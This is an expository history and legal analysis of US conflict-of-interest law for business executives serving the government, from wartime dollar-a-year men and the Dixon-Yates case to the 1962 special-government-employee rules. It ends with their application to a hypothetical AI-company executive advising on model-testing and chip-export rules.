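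The corporation's best-known product was the report *Economic concentration and world war II* (Rose, Houghton and Blair, 1946). According to Heath, it showed that firms with fewer than 500 employees accounted for 52 per cent of manufacturing in 1939 but only 32 per cent in 1944, and that the 250 largest corporations increased their share of the country's usable factories. Time reported that Senator James Murray, presenting the report to the Senate, said 2 per cent of companies had 62 per cent of manufacturing employment. That would leave 38 per cent for all other companies, so Heath's 32 per cent may be a mistake or may measure something other than employment.

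Both numbers describe the country near the height of munitions production. Bombers and warships were built in very large plants, many of which had little work once the orders stopped. The report would have needed figures for the same industries several years after the war to show a lasting change. Among economists who returned to the question, A. D. H. Kaplan, Walter Adams and Horace Gray thought that concentration had increased during the war, while M. A. Adelman and Gardiner Means strongly disagreed.

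Patents are a more convincing example of a lasting advantage. Murray complained that large corporations were getting the patent rights to wartime research that taxpayers had paid for. A patent could keep earning money for years after the excess profits tax and renegotiation had ended. But a company could have won its research contract because it had the best laboratory.

At least one executive in office was thinking about the post-war economy. In May 1942 Philip Reed of General Electric suggested closing small firms and moving their workers, tools and materials to large plants, with the government paying the closed companies' fixed costs. Reed argued that this would win the war fastest and preserve the "backbone of American industry" for the reconstruction afterwards. He may well have believed it, and General Electric would have been only one of many large companies to benefit. The War Production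 Board did not adopt the idea as a general policy, and Congress created the Smaller War Plants Corporation a few weeks later.

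## From unpaid Korean War appointees to the 1962 ethics law

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and by September Congress had passed the Defense Production Act. The Act revived many of the War Production Board's powers over factories and materials. Section 710(b) also allowed the president to employ "persons of outstanding experience and ability without compensation". Officials still called these appointees WOCs.

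On 21 November 1950, President Truman signed *Executive Order 10182*, which set rules for the kind of appointee his committee had attacked in 1942. They look a lot like the rules Nelson had offered him eight years earlier. Agencies were to rely on full-time, salaried staff as far as possible and keep unpaid executives in advisory posts. An unpaid executive could take a managing role only if the job needed outstanding ability that the agency could not get on a salary. The head of the agency had to make the appointment himself and certify in writing that he had looked for a salaried candidate and failed to find one.

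The order also exempted the executives from six conflict-of-interest statutes. One of them, then numbered section 434, made it a crime to act for the government in business with a company in whose profits one had an interest. Another was the 1917 ban on outside salaries. The exemption made Jackson's argument about paid leave unnecessary, because the order openly allowed an executive to stay on the payroll of the company he worked for when he joined the government.

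Truman limited the exemptions. An executive could not negotiate a government contract with his employer or any other firm in which he had a stake, or make recommendations on such a firm's application for relief. But the order referred to "individual applications", so he could still help write a rule for his whole industry. Section 3 of the 1917 law and Nelson's recusal rule had left the same gap.

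The public could learn who these appointees were, with some effort. Agencies filed each appointee's name, post and private employer with the office that publishes the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The office kept the statements for inspection but did not print them. The statements did not list shareholdings.

In 1951 Congress made it a crime for officials to use confidential information to speculate on a commodity exchange, with a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The law would have applied to an official who bought copper futures before a cut in the copper quota, but not to one who returned to his company and told it how much copper its rival had in stock.

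### Celler's hearings

Industry committees also returned, and the Act practically guaranteed that officials would consult them. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, officials who issued a rule under the Act had to attach a statement that they had consulted industry representatives, including trade associations, or that special circumstances had prevented it.

The Justice Department worried that competitors would use these meetings to fix prices. In 1950 it set five conditions for committees that wanted to avoid antitrust trouble. A committee needed a basis in law or an official finding that it was necessary. The government had to draw up the agenda, a full-time official had to call and chair the meetings, and somebody had to keep full minutes. The committee could only advise, and officials had to make every decision. The War Production Board had followed much of this procedure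 in 1944, and Congress later wrote similar rules into the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972.

Emanuel Celler, a New York Democrat and a strong supporter of antitrust law, chaired the House Judiciary Committee and its antitrust subcommittee. In the summer of 1955 he held the hearings published that year as *WOC's and Government Advisory Groups*. The hearings focused on the Business and Defense Services Administration, a Commerce Department agency that had taken over much of the Korean War production work. The agency had a division for each group of industries, and executives on loan headed many of these divisions.

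The subcommittee's *Interim Report of the Antitrust Subcommittee* (1956), issued the following April, concluded that the Commerce Department had virtually abdicated its responsibility, since its officials often automatically approved decisions that business had already made outside the government. Celler also objected to the Business Advisory Council, a group of company heads attached to the department. The council ignored the Justice Department's conditions by meeting in private under a chairman from its own ranks.

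Celler was a Democrat investigating a Republican administration, and he would probably have disliked any arrangement that brought competitors together. But his main finding is plausible because Truman's order had made the practice he described easy. The order limited executives to advisory posts only "so far as possible", and an agency head could put one in charge of a division by certifying that nobody else was suitable.

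Congress tightened the terms in the *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1955*, which Eisenhower signed on 9 August, four days after the last of that summer's hearings. The amendments wrote most of Truman's rules into the statute and added that on matters of policy a WOC could only advise a full-time salaried official, who would make the decision. Each appointee also had to publish the names of every company in which he was an officer or director or had a financial interest, including any interest he had given up in the previous 60 days. He had to report changes every six months, but he did not have to disclose the value of his interests.

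Eisenhower's *Executive Order 10647* (1955) filled in the details that November. It counted salaries, bonuses, stock options and pensions as financial interests. It also improved on Nelson's test by requiring an agency head to summarise why he had found no salaried candidate, not just certify that he had found none.

The amendments changed two other rules that could favour established companies. When the president divided a scarce material among civilian users, he still had to base each business's share on what it had received in normal times, but he now also had to consider the needs of new firms. Congress also limited antitrust protection for new agreements among companies to those covering exchanges connected with military equipment. The attorney general had 90 days to review existing agreements and withdraw approval from any that harmed competition more than they helped defence.

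Like the War Production Board's committees, the 1955 rule on policy advice still depended on salaried officials who knew enough to disagree.

Congress tried to address the shortage of such people by authorising a reserve of executives whom the government would train before an emergency. *Executive Order 10660* (Eisenhower, 1956) set up this National Defense Executive Reserve, with members from business, other parts of civilian life and government. They would have learned how government worked before taking charge of anything, although most would still have come from the same companies.

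### The defence secretary's shares

Two men named Charles E. Wilson appear in this history. One, from General Electric, had been Nelson's deputy at the War Production Board, and Truman brought him back in December 1950 to direct mobilisation for the Korean War. The other was president of General Motors until Eisenhower chose him as secretary of defence. Newspapers called them "Electric Charlie" and "Engine Charlie".

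Charles Erwin "Engine Charlie" Wilson owned about $2.5 million of General Motors stock in January 1953 and wanted to keep it. His company was the country's largest defence contractor, and section 434 applied to him because he was not an unpaid appointee (WOC) and had no exemption. At his confirmation hearing, senators asked whether he could make a decision that hurt General Motors. He said he could, but he couldn't imagine having to, because he had always thought that "what was good for our country was good for General Motors, and vice versa". The Senate Armed Services Committee insisted that he sell, and the Senate confirmed him after he agreed.

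At the same time, a General Motors vice-president serving as a WOC could keep both his shares and his salary. There was some sense in this difference, though it looks unfair to Wilson. The vice-president could leave General Motors contracts to a colleague. A defence secretary would have had trouble avoiding all business with the Pentagon's largest supplier, and anyone he handed a decision to would have been his subordinate. Because recusal works badly for the head of a department, he has to sell his shares.

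Wilson presumably still believed what he had told the senators about the country and General Motors after he had sold.

### Dixon-Yates

The Eisenhower administration also borrowed people outside the Defense Production Act. The best known was Adolphe Wenzell, a vice-president and director of First Boston, a large investment bank. The following account relies on the facts in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co.* (1961).

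Eisenhower wanted private companies or local communities to build more of the country's power plants. His budget director, Joseph Dodge, therefore refused to fund a plant that the publicly owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) wanted to build for Memphis. The TVA replied that it would then have to take power from another customer, the Atomic Energy Commission. So officials looked for a private company to build a plant near Memphis. The commission would pay for the electricity, which would go to the TVA to replace the power the commission was using elsewhere.

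Wenzell had already worked for Dodge. In May 1953 First Boston's chairman, George Woods, offered the bank's help with the new policy, and Dodge asked for someone to study how much the government was subsidising the TVA. Wenzell spent one or two days a week on this until September. The government paid him $10 a day for living expenses, plus travel. First Boston continued to pay his salary and a yearly bonus based on the business he brought in. He saw confidential TVA files, and his report included unrequested advice that private or municipal plants should meet the region's future demand. He later showed the report to Woods, although Dodge had told him to show it to no one.

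In January 1954 the Budget Bureau asked Wenzell back to help with the Memphis plant. Dodge's deputy, Rowland Hughes, wanted him to use his influence with the private power companies to hurry them along. Wenzell already knew one of the people he dealt with, Edgar Dixon, the president of Middle South Utilities. He went to the main meeting on 20 January as the bureau's only representative and brought an assistant from First Boston.

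He specialized in the interest rate at which the builders could borrow. The rate directly affected the government, because interest was the largest part of the fixed charge it would pay for the electricity. The later financing plan allowed up to $120 million of debt, on which an extra quarter of a percentage point would have cost $300,000 a year.

On a flight to New York on 4 February, Dixon asked Wenzell, as a "personal favor", for First Boston's opinion on what interest rate the market would require. Wenzell consulted his colleagues at the bank and gave Dixon the figures ten days later. On 19 February, Wenzell was the only government representative at the meeting where Dixon asked for the support of Eugene Yates, chairman of the Southern Company, another utility group. Yates joined the next day. Wenzell then put the interest figures in a letter on First Boston's stationery and signed it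 as an officer of the bank. Dixon and Yates submitted their first proposal on 25 February and made it conditional on borrowing at Wenzell's rate.

By then several people had noticed the problem. Dixon's lawyer warned around 20 February that First Boston was the obvious choice to arrange the loans, because it had financed a similar plant. Wenzell told Hughes on 23 February that people might accuse him of using his government position to get business for the bank, but Hughes thought he was exaggerating. First Boston's lawyers told Wenzell to resign from the bureau immediately and in writing, and repeated the advice in March. A colleague at the bureau said he was "working both sides of the street". Wenzell kept saying that he would resign, but he never did and only stopped working for the bureau in early April.

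On 12 April Dixon and Yates submitted a second, cheaper proposal. They met First Boston about the financing the same day, and Wenzell attended as a vice-president of the bank. First Boston eventually agreed with another bank, Lehman Brothers, to split the fee 60 to 40. First Boston decided during 1954 to take no fee, but did not announce this until February 1955, the day after Senator Lister Hill attacked Wenzell's double role in a speech.

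The commission had signed the contract in November 1954. Eisenhower cancelled it the following July because Memphis had decided to build its own plant. During the dispute in Congress over Wenzell, the commission then declared that the contract had never been binding. The company that Dixon and Yates had set up sued for its expenses, and a divided Court of Claims awarded it $1,867,545.56.

### Voiding a contract without finding corruption

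The evidence is mixed on whether Wenzell harmed the government. The first proposal would have cost over $7 million a year more than the TVA's own plant, but Wenzell told the Budget Bureau that the proposal's cost estimates were too high, and he suggested the independent expert who confirmed this. He also did not negotiate the final contract, which the government left to a team that the Court of Claims called "competent and aggressive". However, the court found that he had edited a letter in which Dixon and Yates planned to rebut the government's criticisms, though they never sent it.

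Without trying to settle the question, the Supreme Court reversed the award in January 1961, by six votes to three, and held that the government owed the company nothing. Chief Justice Earl Warren reasoned that section 434 did not require proof of corruption or of any loss. Congress had passed the original version in 1863, after a House committee exposed fraud in Civil War purchasing, to keep officials out of situations that would tempt them. Warren's remark about "even the most well-meaning men" comes from this opinion.

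The company argued that Wenzell was not a government agent because he had taken no oath and drew no salary. Warren answered that an unpaid representative was just as likely to put his own interests first. He also found it irrelevant that Wenzell had never signed anything. If the law applied only to the last stage of a negotiation, an official with a conflict could settle the important terms and step aside before the formalities. Warren also rejected the argument that Wenzell could be trusted because he shared the administration's views on private power. He reasoned that an agent who agrees with his superiors is likely to get more responsibility, so a conflict of interest can do more damage.

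Wenzell's best excuse was that Hughes and Dodge knew about his job at the bank. The Court held that they had no power to exempt him, since a superior might fail to understand the conflict or might even share it. Their knowledge was also a poor safeguard because they wanted the deal, while the Atomic Energy Commission, which was reluctant and had to sign the contract, did not learn what Wenzell had been doing for Dixon until December 1954.

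The Court still had to explain why the company should lose its money, since section 434 didn't mention contracts. The maximum penalty was a $2,000 fine and two years in prison for the official. Warren reasoned that punishing Wenzell alone would leave the public paying for the kind of deal Congress had tried to prevent. Corruption is also hard to detect. An adviser can concede a point too easily or fail to press an objection in ways that the contract won't show, so the government would seldom be able to prove it. The Court therefore held the contract unenforceable whether or not anyone had cheated. It added that Dixon and Yates had known about the conflict almost from the start and had encouraged it.

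Justice John Harlan, writing for the three Supreme Court dissenters, agreed that Wenzell had acted for the government and that his superiors' approval was irrelevant. But he did not think a mere chance of future business was an "interest" in the contract. First Boston had no promise of the work, even an informal one, while Wenzell was at the bureau, so any favour he did Dixon might have helped a rival bank instead. Harlan also complained that the majority had not settled how likely the business had to be. It had used "substantial probability", "likely" and "substantial possibility" interchangeably, which he thought gave a layman no help in avoiding a criminal offence.

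He was right about the vagueness, but his economic argument is weaker, because an even chance of a $1 million fee is still worth a lot to a banker whose bonus depends on new business. Wenzell himself had raised the problem with Hughes in February.

Open Casebook treats the decision as something of a high point in American ethics law, though it restricted advisers somewhat less than that suggests. Warren said the law stopped a person from doing the government's business only where he might profit from the result, so Wenzell could have gone on studying the TVA or advising on plants that First Boston had no prospect of financing.

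### The lawyers' complaint

While the Dixon-Yates case was still in the courts, the New York City Bar argued in *Conflict of Interest and Federal Service* (1960) that the old statutes kept useful people, especially part-time advisers, out of government and did too little about some modern conflicts.

Congress had written most of these laws to address a different problem, which was that officials in the mid-nineteenth century took money to push private claims through the departments. The Bar's book, quoted by the Office of Government Ethics, described the result as "influence peddling, information selling, and dissipation of public funds". The rules Congress wrote were sensible for full-time clerks. An 1853 law barred officials from acting for people with claims against the government, and an 1864 law barred them from taking pay for services in almost any matter before a department in which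 the government had an interest.

They made much less sense for a lawyer who advised the Interior Department two days a month. Under the 1864 law, he could commit a crime by accepting a fee for representing a client in an unrelated tax dispute. Read literally, the law applied even if he had finished the work before joining the government but was paid afterward. A partner in a law firm could hardly take the job without rearranging his income.

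The 1853 law, by contrast, was too narrow. Courts had interpreted "claims" to mean only demands for money, so an official could represent a private party seeking a licence.

It is hard to know how many advisers these laws deterred, because people who decline a post rarely leave a record. Nelson's warning about frightened businessmen is hard to test for the same reason, but the lawyers had better grounds for their complaint. Nelson's executives disliked public criticism, while a lawyer reading the 1864 statute could see that taking the post might make his ordinary practice illegal. Congress had effectively admitted the problem by exempting WOCs from the same laws. Wenzell's case is a poor argument for keeping the old rules untouched, because the rule that caught him was the ban on doing business in which he had a stake, and reformers had no need to weaken that ban.

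### Kennedy's compromise

President John F. Kennedy took up both complaints in a message to Congress on 27 April 1961, less than four months after the Supreme Court's decision. He argued that the existing statutes allowed officials some private interests that were incompatible with public office, and also needlessly hindered recruiting, especially of consultants and other temporary staff. He sent a draft bill with the message.

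Kennedy did not wait for the bill, which took 18 months to become law. His memorandum of 9 February 1962, *Preventing Conflicts of Interest on the Part of Advisers and Consultants to the Government*, told agencies how to apply the old statutes to part-time advisers. It warned advisers not to use inside information or their position for private gain, and told agencies to collect statements of their outside jobs and financial interests. He could issue these instructions without Congress, but he could not narrow the 1864 law.

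In Public Law 87-849, which Kennedy signed on 23 October 1962, Congress created the category of special government employee. The definition, now in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, covers temporary service "with or without compensation", so Wenzell would easily have met it.

Congress tightened the rules on regular officials representing private parties, which now covered licences, contracts, investigations and other particular matters as well as claims for money. Anyone who paid an official for this work also became liable. Congress made the same rules much lighter for special government employees. They were mainly barred from representing private parties in cases involving specific parties in which they had personally taken part for the government, with a further restriction on those who served more than 60 days in an agency. The Interior Department's lawyer could now collect his fee in the tax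 dispute. According to the Office of Government Ethics, the lighter rules removed a significant barrier to recruiting experts for short periods, which had been one of the law's main purposes.

Congress also let special government employees keep their outside salaries by exempting them, and anyone serving without pay, from the successor to the 1917 ban. This ended the legal argument over company pay that had begun with the first dollar-a-year men, because executives no longer needed an emergency statute or a theory about paid leave to justify it.

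Congress did not go as far in relaxing the rule that had been applied to Wenzell. Section 208, which replaced section 434, barred temporary and permanent officials alike from taking part in a particular matter in which they or their employers had a financial interest. It expressly counted giving advice as taking part. Under section 208, Wenzell could not have defended himself by arguing that he was only a consultant or that the bank's fee would not have gone to him.

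But section 208 allowed waivers. An official who fully disclosed his interest could take part if the person responsible for his appointment decided beforehand, in writing, that the interest was too small to be likely to affect his work. The Supreme Court had refused to let superiors excuse a conflict, since they might misunderstand it or share it, but Congress now gave them that power. This was reasonable for an adviser with a few shares in a large company. In Wenzell's case, the decision might have gone to Hughes, who had already said that the danger was exaggerated. Hughes would at least have had to put his opinion in writing, which might have made him think harder about it.

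Congress also limited the law by adding the word "particular" to the ban on paid representation. The House Judiciary Committee explained that the ban concerned a specific case or matter and not "a general area of activity". On that reading, the law largely did not cover the broadest policy questions, on which an industry's outlook matters most.

### What remains of section 710(b)

After 1962 the government had less need for separate rules for unpaid executives. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson revoked the exemptions in Eisenhower's order. Congress removed them from the Defense Production Act in 2009, so a WOC appointed today comes under the ordinary conflict-of-interest laws.

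The rest of section 710(b) is still in the U.S. Code. The president can appoint unpaid people of outstanding ability, but the agency must certify that it could not find a salaried candidate. These appointees can advise on policy but not make it, and the agency still publishes the names of their private employers.

Other safeguards have weakened. Since 1992, appointees not required to file a public financial report under the general ethics law have filed a confidential one with their agency, so the lists of holdings are no longer published. In 2009 Congress dropped the instruction to avoid conflicts "to as great an extent as possible" when appointing people and assigning their duties. The same amendments cut the survey of appointments from once every three months to once every two years.

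The Act and its section 710(b) are temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives the Act's latest expiry date as 30 September 2026. President Donald Trump used the Act in October to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026), so Congress has presumably extended it again. An agency no longer needs the Act to get an executive's help for a few months, because it can appoint him as a special government employee.

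## What the rules for special government employees require

Suppose the Commerce Department wants advice from an executive at a frontier AI developer whose shares are not publicly traded. She would work for the department on 70 days over the coming year while keeping her job at the company. She would also keep $4 million in unvested stock units, which become shares only if she still works there on certain dates. The department wants her to help write rules on how developers must test new models, revise the limits on chip exports, and choose the supplier for a contract that her company hopes to win.

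She can lawfully take the job, but a few criminal statutes and the regulations that interpret them determine how much of the work she can do. The Federal Labor Relations Authority's *Selected Conflict of Interest Statutes* reproduces the statutes.

### Counting the days

The 130-day limit in section 202 of Title 18 applies to the number of days an agency expects a special government employee to work in the next 365. The agency makes this estimate before the employee starts. *Counting Days of Service for Special Government Employees*, a memo Cusick (2007) wrote as director of the Office of Government Ethics, says that a good-faith estimate fixes the employee's status for the whole year, even if she works more days than expected. The agency must make a new estimate for the following year, taking the first year's total into account.

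An executive who expects to work 120 days and works 150 doesn't lose the lighter rules for special government employees partway through the year. The limit on days affects the executive's status in practice only when the agency next estimates how many days the executive will work.

Part of a day of service counts as a whole day. In 2005 the Defense Department asked to count hours instead, at least toward a separate 60-day limit on representing private clients. If eight hours counted as one day, an adviser who attended a two-hour meeting on each of 70 days would have served only 17.5 days. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected the idea in *Days of Service by Special Government Employees* (2007), because "day" ordinarily means a calendar day and the executive branch had counted partial days as whole days since 1963.

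Cusick allowed some exceptions for unpaid work. The executive need not count a day on which she only fills in a personnel form, sends a two-sentence email or spends 15 minutes reading an article for a meeting. The day does count if the government pays her for any of this, and a day full of short messages counts even if she is unpaid.

These exceptions are sensible, but they make the total hard for outsiders to check. In September 2025, members of Congress asked David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, how many days he had worked, because the figure was not public (letter from the Office of Senator Warren, 2025).

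### Who can read her financial report

The executive must also report her finances. She files a public report only if she works more than 60 days in a calendar year and her post is above a certain pay level, which the Office of Government Ethics updates every January. Most other temporary officials file a confidential report with their agency. Both forms list assets, but only the public one gives their values, as ranges.

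At 70 days, whether the public can see her holdings depends on her government pay. If the department pays her at a senior rate, anyone can look up her stock units. If she is unpaid, her report will usually be confidential, and the public may know where she works but not that she has $4 million at stake. This is backwards, because an unpaid adviser who lives on her company's money has at least as large a conflict as a paid one. Congress seems to have understood this in 1955, when it made unpaid executives publish the names of the companies in which they had an interest.

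### Speaking for the company

Sections 203 and 205 restrict officials who represent private parties in dealings with the government. Section 205 bans acting as someone's agent or attorney, paid or unpaid. Section 203 bans accepting pay for such representation, even if a colleague does it, so it can stop an official who is a law partner from taking her share of the firm's fees for that work.

The lighter version for special government employees covers only matters involving specific parties, such as a contract, a licence application or a lawsuit. At first, it covers only those the adviser has worked on for the government. Once she has served more than 60 days in the past 365, it also covers any such matter pending in her own department. Days at another department don't count toward the 60.

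Our executive passes that limit on her 61st day. Until then, she could advise the Commerce Department one day and pitch a contract to it for her company the next, provided she had played no official part in that contract. After that, she could not approach the department on the company's behalf about any contract or licence pending there. She would also have to be careful about accepting a bonus for a contract the company won, since part of it might count as pay for her colleagues' pitch to the department.

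Neither section stops her from lobbying on a general rule. Throughout her 70 days, she could argue the company's case on model testing to the department she advises. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* (2023) would still forbid her to exploit her office or use non-public information for the company's benefit. The freedom to lobby has some logic, because her listeners would know that she was speaking for the company, just as everyone knew that Benjamin Oehlert's wartime memos came from Coca-Cola. When she discusses the same rules as an official, her listeners are entitled to expect that she is not speaking for the company, and section 208 applies.

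### When a financial stake makes advice a crime

An official breaks section 208 if she takes part personally and substantially in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if she acts wilfully. The law also treats certain other interests as hers, including those of her spouse, minor children, employer and any company with which she is negotiating a job.

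The executive therefore has two conflicts over the testing rules. Suppose the rules would cost each developer $20 million a year and her units would give her 0.1 per cent of the company. Her own share of the cost would be $20,000 a year. Because she works for the company, section 208 also treats its full $20 million interest as hers. Either interest alone would disqualify her, so she would still be disqualified if she gave up the units but kept the job, or if she resigned but was able to keep the units.

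Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208*, an official takes part "personally" if she does the work or actively supervises a subordinate who does it, and "substantially" if her part is significant to the matter, even if it doesn't determine the result. A single remark at a critical step can be substantial, even though weeks of routine paperwork may not be. Advice also counts, so it is no defense that someone else signed the rule.

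The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the interest. An effect is direct if a close causal link connects the decision to the gain or loss and does not depend on speculative or unrelated events. It is predictable if there is a real possibility that it will happen. The amount is irrelevant, so the effect would count even if the testing rules would cost the executive only $20,000.

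### Why broad policy escapes

The most important limit for AI policy is the term "particular matter". The regulations use the term for decisions that focus on specific people or companies, or on a "discrete and identifiable class" of them. A safety rule for meat-packing plants is a particular matter because it applies to one industry, but a change to the health and safety rules for every employer in the country is not, because that group is large and diverse.

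Like the meat-packing example, a testing rule for companies that train the most powerful models is clearly a particular matter. Section 208 covers any "other particular matter" besides those it lists, and the regulations treat narrowly focused rules and legislation as coming within that phrase. Some people might argue that a criminal statute should not stretch this far, since section 208 lists contracts, claims, applications and so on but not rule-making, which the definition in section 207 does mention.

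Suppose the department asks the executive how the country could build power stations and transmission lines faster. Section 208 doesn't apply, because every household and business uses electricity and the question is therefore one of broad policy. But her company may have data centres waiting for power. She could then recommend an energy policy that would save the company $500 million without committing a crime, even though it would be a crime to recommend the company for a $10 million order.

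Congress had good reason to leave broad policy out of the conflict-of-interest rules. Every official pays taxes, and most have savings or a mortgage. If general economic interests counted as conflicts, nobody could advise the president on interest rates or income tax. Broad policies also tend to involve many decision-makers, so one biased adviser has less effect on them than on a contract.

That reason is weaker for AI because nearly everyone may soon use the technology, while only a few companies make the most advanced models. If an adviser recommended that the government avoid new regulation of software in general, a handful of developers might get most of the benefit. An ethics officer should ask whose interests a discussion concerns, but officials can easily describe a policy in broad terms. A conversation can also move from the national economy to a clause about frontier developers.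 The executive would then have to leave the room, but she may be the only person there who knows this.

### Small holdings and large waivers

Section 208(b)(2) lets the Office of Government Ethics exempt interests that are too remote or too small to matter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* allows officials to keep diversified mutual funds of any value. Its rules for funds that concentrate on one industry are stricter. In one example, an Energy Department employee with $75,000 in a fund of utility companies can't use the exemption for diversified funds to work on a matter affecting a utility in the fund. Many people now invest in funds built around a theme, which could be AI. In September 2024, the office issued guidance on which of these funds count as diversified.

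Officials may also own small amounts of publicly traded stock. The usual limits are $15,000 if the company is a party to the matter and $25,000 if it is only one of many affected by a general rule, with a total of $50,000 across all the affected companies. The executive doesn't qualify, because her company's shares aren't publicly traded and her holding is far above these limits.

She would need one of two waivers. Any official can ask for the first, the 1962 waiver under section 208(b)(1), which covers interests too small to be likely to affect the official's work. The second, under section 208(b)(3), is open only to special government employees who serve on advisory committees and to candidates for those committees. To grant it, the appointing official reviews her financial report and certifies that the need for her services outweighs the potential conflict.

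Suppose the executive is worth $5 million, so that her units are 80 per cent of her wealth. It would be very hard to say honestly that the interest was insubstantial, so a 208(b)(1) waiver should fail. A 208(b)(3) waiver would not require that finding. The appointing official could admit that the stake was huge and still conclude that the committee's need for her outweighed the potential conflict of interest, perhaps because only a few people had run safety tests on models of that size.

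In practice the two tests are closer than the statute suggests. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers* lists "the need for the employee's services" among the factors for a 208(b)(1) waiver, along with the sensitivity of the matter and possible changes to the official's duties. An agency's need for an adviser doesn't affect whether $4 million could influence her. If anything, an agency that badly needs her has a motive to underrate her conflict.

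Agencies must provide copies of either kind of waiver on request, though they may withhold some information. In July 2024 the Office of Government Ethics announced that it would also list people with 208(b)(1) waivers in its online collection. This should help people learn of waivers they wouldn't otherwise know to request.

### Serving on a committee

Another exception lets advisory committee members work on a general rule that affects their outside employer, so long as it has no "special or distinct effect" on them or the employer beyond its effect on the whole class, according to a training page from the Department of Health and Human Services. The regulations give the example of a chemist at a drug company who helps a committee draft standards for trials of AIDS vaccines. Her company is developing such a vaccine, but so are others, so she may take part.

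The exemption covers the interest that comes from having the job but not stock in the employer, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014). If the chemist owned a large block of her company's shares, she would still need a waiver.

A lawyer could argue that the exemption covers the executive's unvested stock units, as it covers her salary, because she doesn't yet own any shares and the units are simply part of her pay. This argument is weak because the value of the units rises and falls with the company's shares, which is presumably why the regulation leaves stock out of the exemption. If she relied on the argument and it failed, she would have committed a crime, so a careful ethics officer would insist on a 208(b)(3) waiver.

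An official on leave from a university has more latitude than one on leave from a company. The academic may work on general rules that affect the university, even without sitting on a committee, again provided that the rules do not affect it specially. The professor whom MIT lent to the Navy would have benefited from this.

The department could avoid all these rules by appointing the executive as a representative. A special government employee on a committee gives her independent judgement, while a representative speaks for an outside group, such as AI developers. A representative isn't a government employee, so she doesn't have to file an ethics report, and sections 203 to 209 don't apply to her. The arrangement is honest if everyone understands it. The War Industries Board made much the same distinction in 1918 between its commodity sections and the industry's war service committees.

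An agency is being dishonest if it wants an expert's independent opinion but calls her a representative to avoid paperwork. In 2005 the Office of Government Ethics issued *Federal Advisory Committee Appointments* to help ethics officials distinguish representatives from special government employees. A sensible check is whether the appointment names the group she speaks for. If it doesn't, the public will probably take her advice as her own.

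### Balance and openness

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires a committee's membership as a whole to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", as quoted in *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure. Agencies must also make sure that neither the appointing official nor any special interest inappropriately influences the committee's advice.

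The balance requirement is the only part of the current rules that does much to offset an industry's outlook, because a balanced committee includes people who learned the subject outside the industry. But the Act doesn't define balance. A committee on model testing could have one member from each of six rival developers and claim to represent a range of views. It could also include university researchers, companies that buy AI systems and people who investigate accidents. The agency chooses which differences count, and courts have disagreed about whether they can review its choice.

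The rules on openness are easier to enforce. A committee must announce its meetings in advance, keep minutes, make its papers available and normally let the public attend. Someone who thought the executive was pushing her company's preferred test could read what she had said and object. But agencies can close meetings that deal with classified information or trade secrets, and an agency would probably close many meetings of a committee on chip exports.

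The Act applies to groups, so the department could get the same advice by talking to six executives separately, without having to hold a public meeting or seek a balance of views. But the executives would then be ineligible for the committee exemption and a 208(b)(3) waiver. Avoiding the Act therefore makes section 208 harder to satisfy, though an agency loses nothing if it only wants to discuss broad policy.

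### The company's money and the executive's return

Section 209, the successor to the 1917 ban on outside salaries, exempts special government employees, so the company can keep paying the executive and her units can keep vesting.

If she joined as a regular salaried official for a year, the ban would apply, and someone would have to explain why the units were not pay for her government work. The government recently gave such an explanation for less senior people. Its planned Tech Force would recruit technology workers who take one or two years of unpaid leave from their companies, which is too long for special government employees. The Office of Personnel Management asked whether stock units they had received earlier could keep vesting. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concludes that they generally can. It reasons that the vesting is not pay for government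 service, because the companies awarded the units for earlier work and would also let them vest during other kinds of leave.

Robert Jackson had reasoned similarly about MIT's professor in 1940. But MIT paid a salary that didn't depend on naval policy, while stock units can gain or lose value because of what the government does. The 2026 opinion deals with this by assuming that recruits will stay out of any matter affecting their companies. It also assumes that they will work on technical projects rather than make policy, and it doesn't cover executives' pay packages or start-ups. It would be a poor guide for our executive. The arrangement's safety depends on recusal under section 208, which doesn't cover the broad policy on which a senior person would spend much of her time.

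The lawyers also advised companies to settle any discretionary stock awards before deciding whom to nominate. Otherwise an award could look like payment for serving in government.

When the executive returns to her company full time, section 207 permanently bars her from contacting government officials to influence them on the company's behalf about any specific-party matter in which she took a substantial part as an official. A two-year ban covers specific-party matters that were pending under her official responsibility during her last year in government. According to notes in the U.S. Code, special government employees usually have no such responsibility, so this ban will rarely affect them.

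Senior officials also have to wait a year before lobbying their old agency on anything. Special government employees with fewer than 60 days of service in their final year are exempt. With 70 days of service, the executive could come under this ban if the department had paid her at a high enough rate, but she normally would not if she had been unpaid.

These rules ban contact with officials, so she could still tell her colleagues whom to call and what to say. The original 1962 bill would also have forbidden former officials to "aid or assist" others in matters they had handled, but the House Judiciary Committee removed those words. The permanent ban doesn't cover general rules, so she could help write the testing rules and later lobby to change them. An exception for scientific and technological information, given under procedures the agency accepts, might also let her contact officials herself,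 since much of what a developer tells them about its models is technical.

### What the executive can do

The results depend on how the department appoints her.

| Task | Adviser appointed on her own | Special government employee on a committee | Industry representative on a committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing rules | Barred without a waiver | Job exempt, but stock units need a waiver | May speak for developers |
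| Chip exports | Barred without a waiver if the effect on her company is direct | Job exempt, but stock units need a waiver if the effect is direct | May speak for developers |
| Contract her company seeks | Barred | Barred | Outside section 208, but procurement rules should keep her out |

The testing rules are a particular matter because they apply to a small class of companies and would directly affect her company's costs and when it could release models. As a lone adviser, she would need a 208(b)(1) waiver, which her $4 million stake should rule out. On a committee, the employment exemption would cover the company's interest, and a 208(b)(3) waiver could cover her own. She would lose the exemption if the rules had a special effect on her company, for instance because they applied only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power and no rival had yet trained one.

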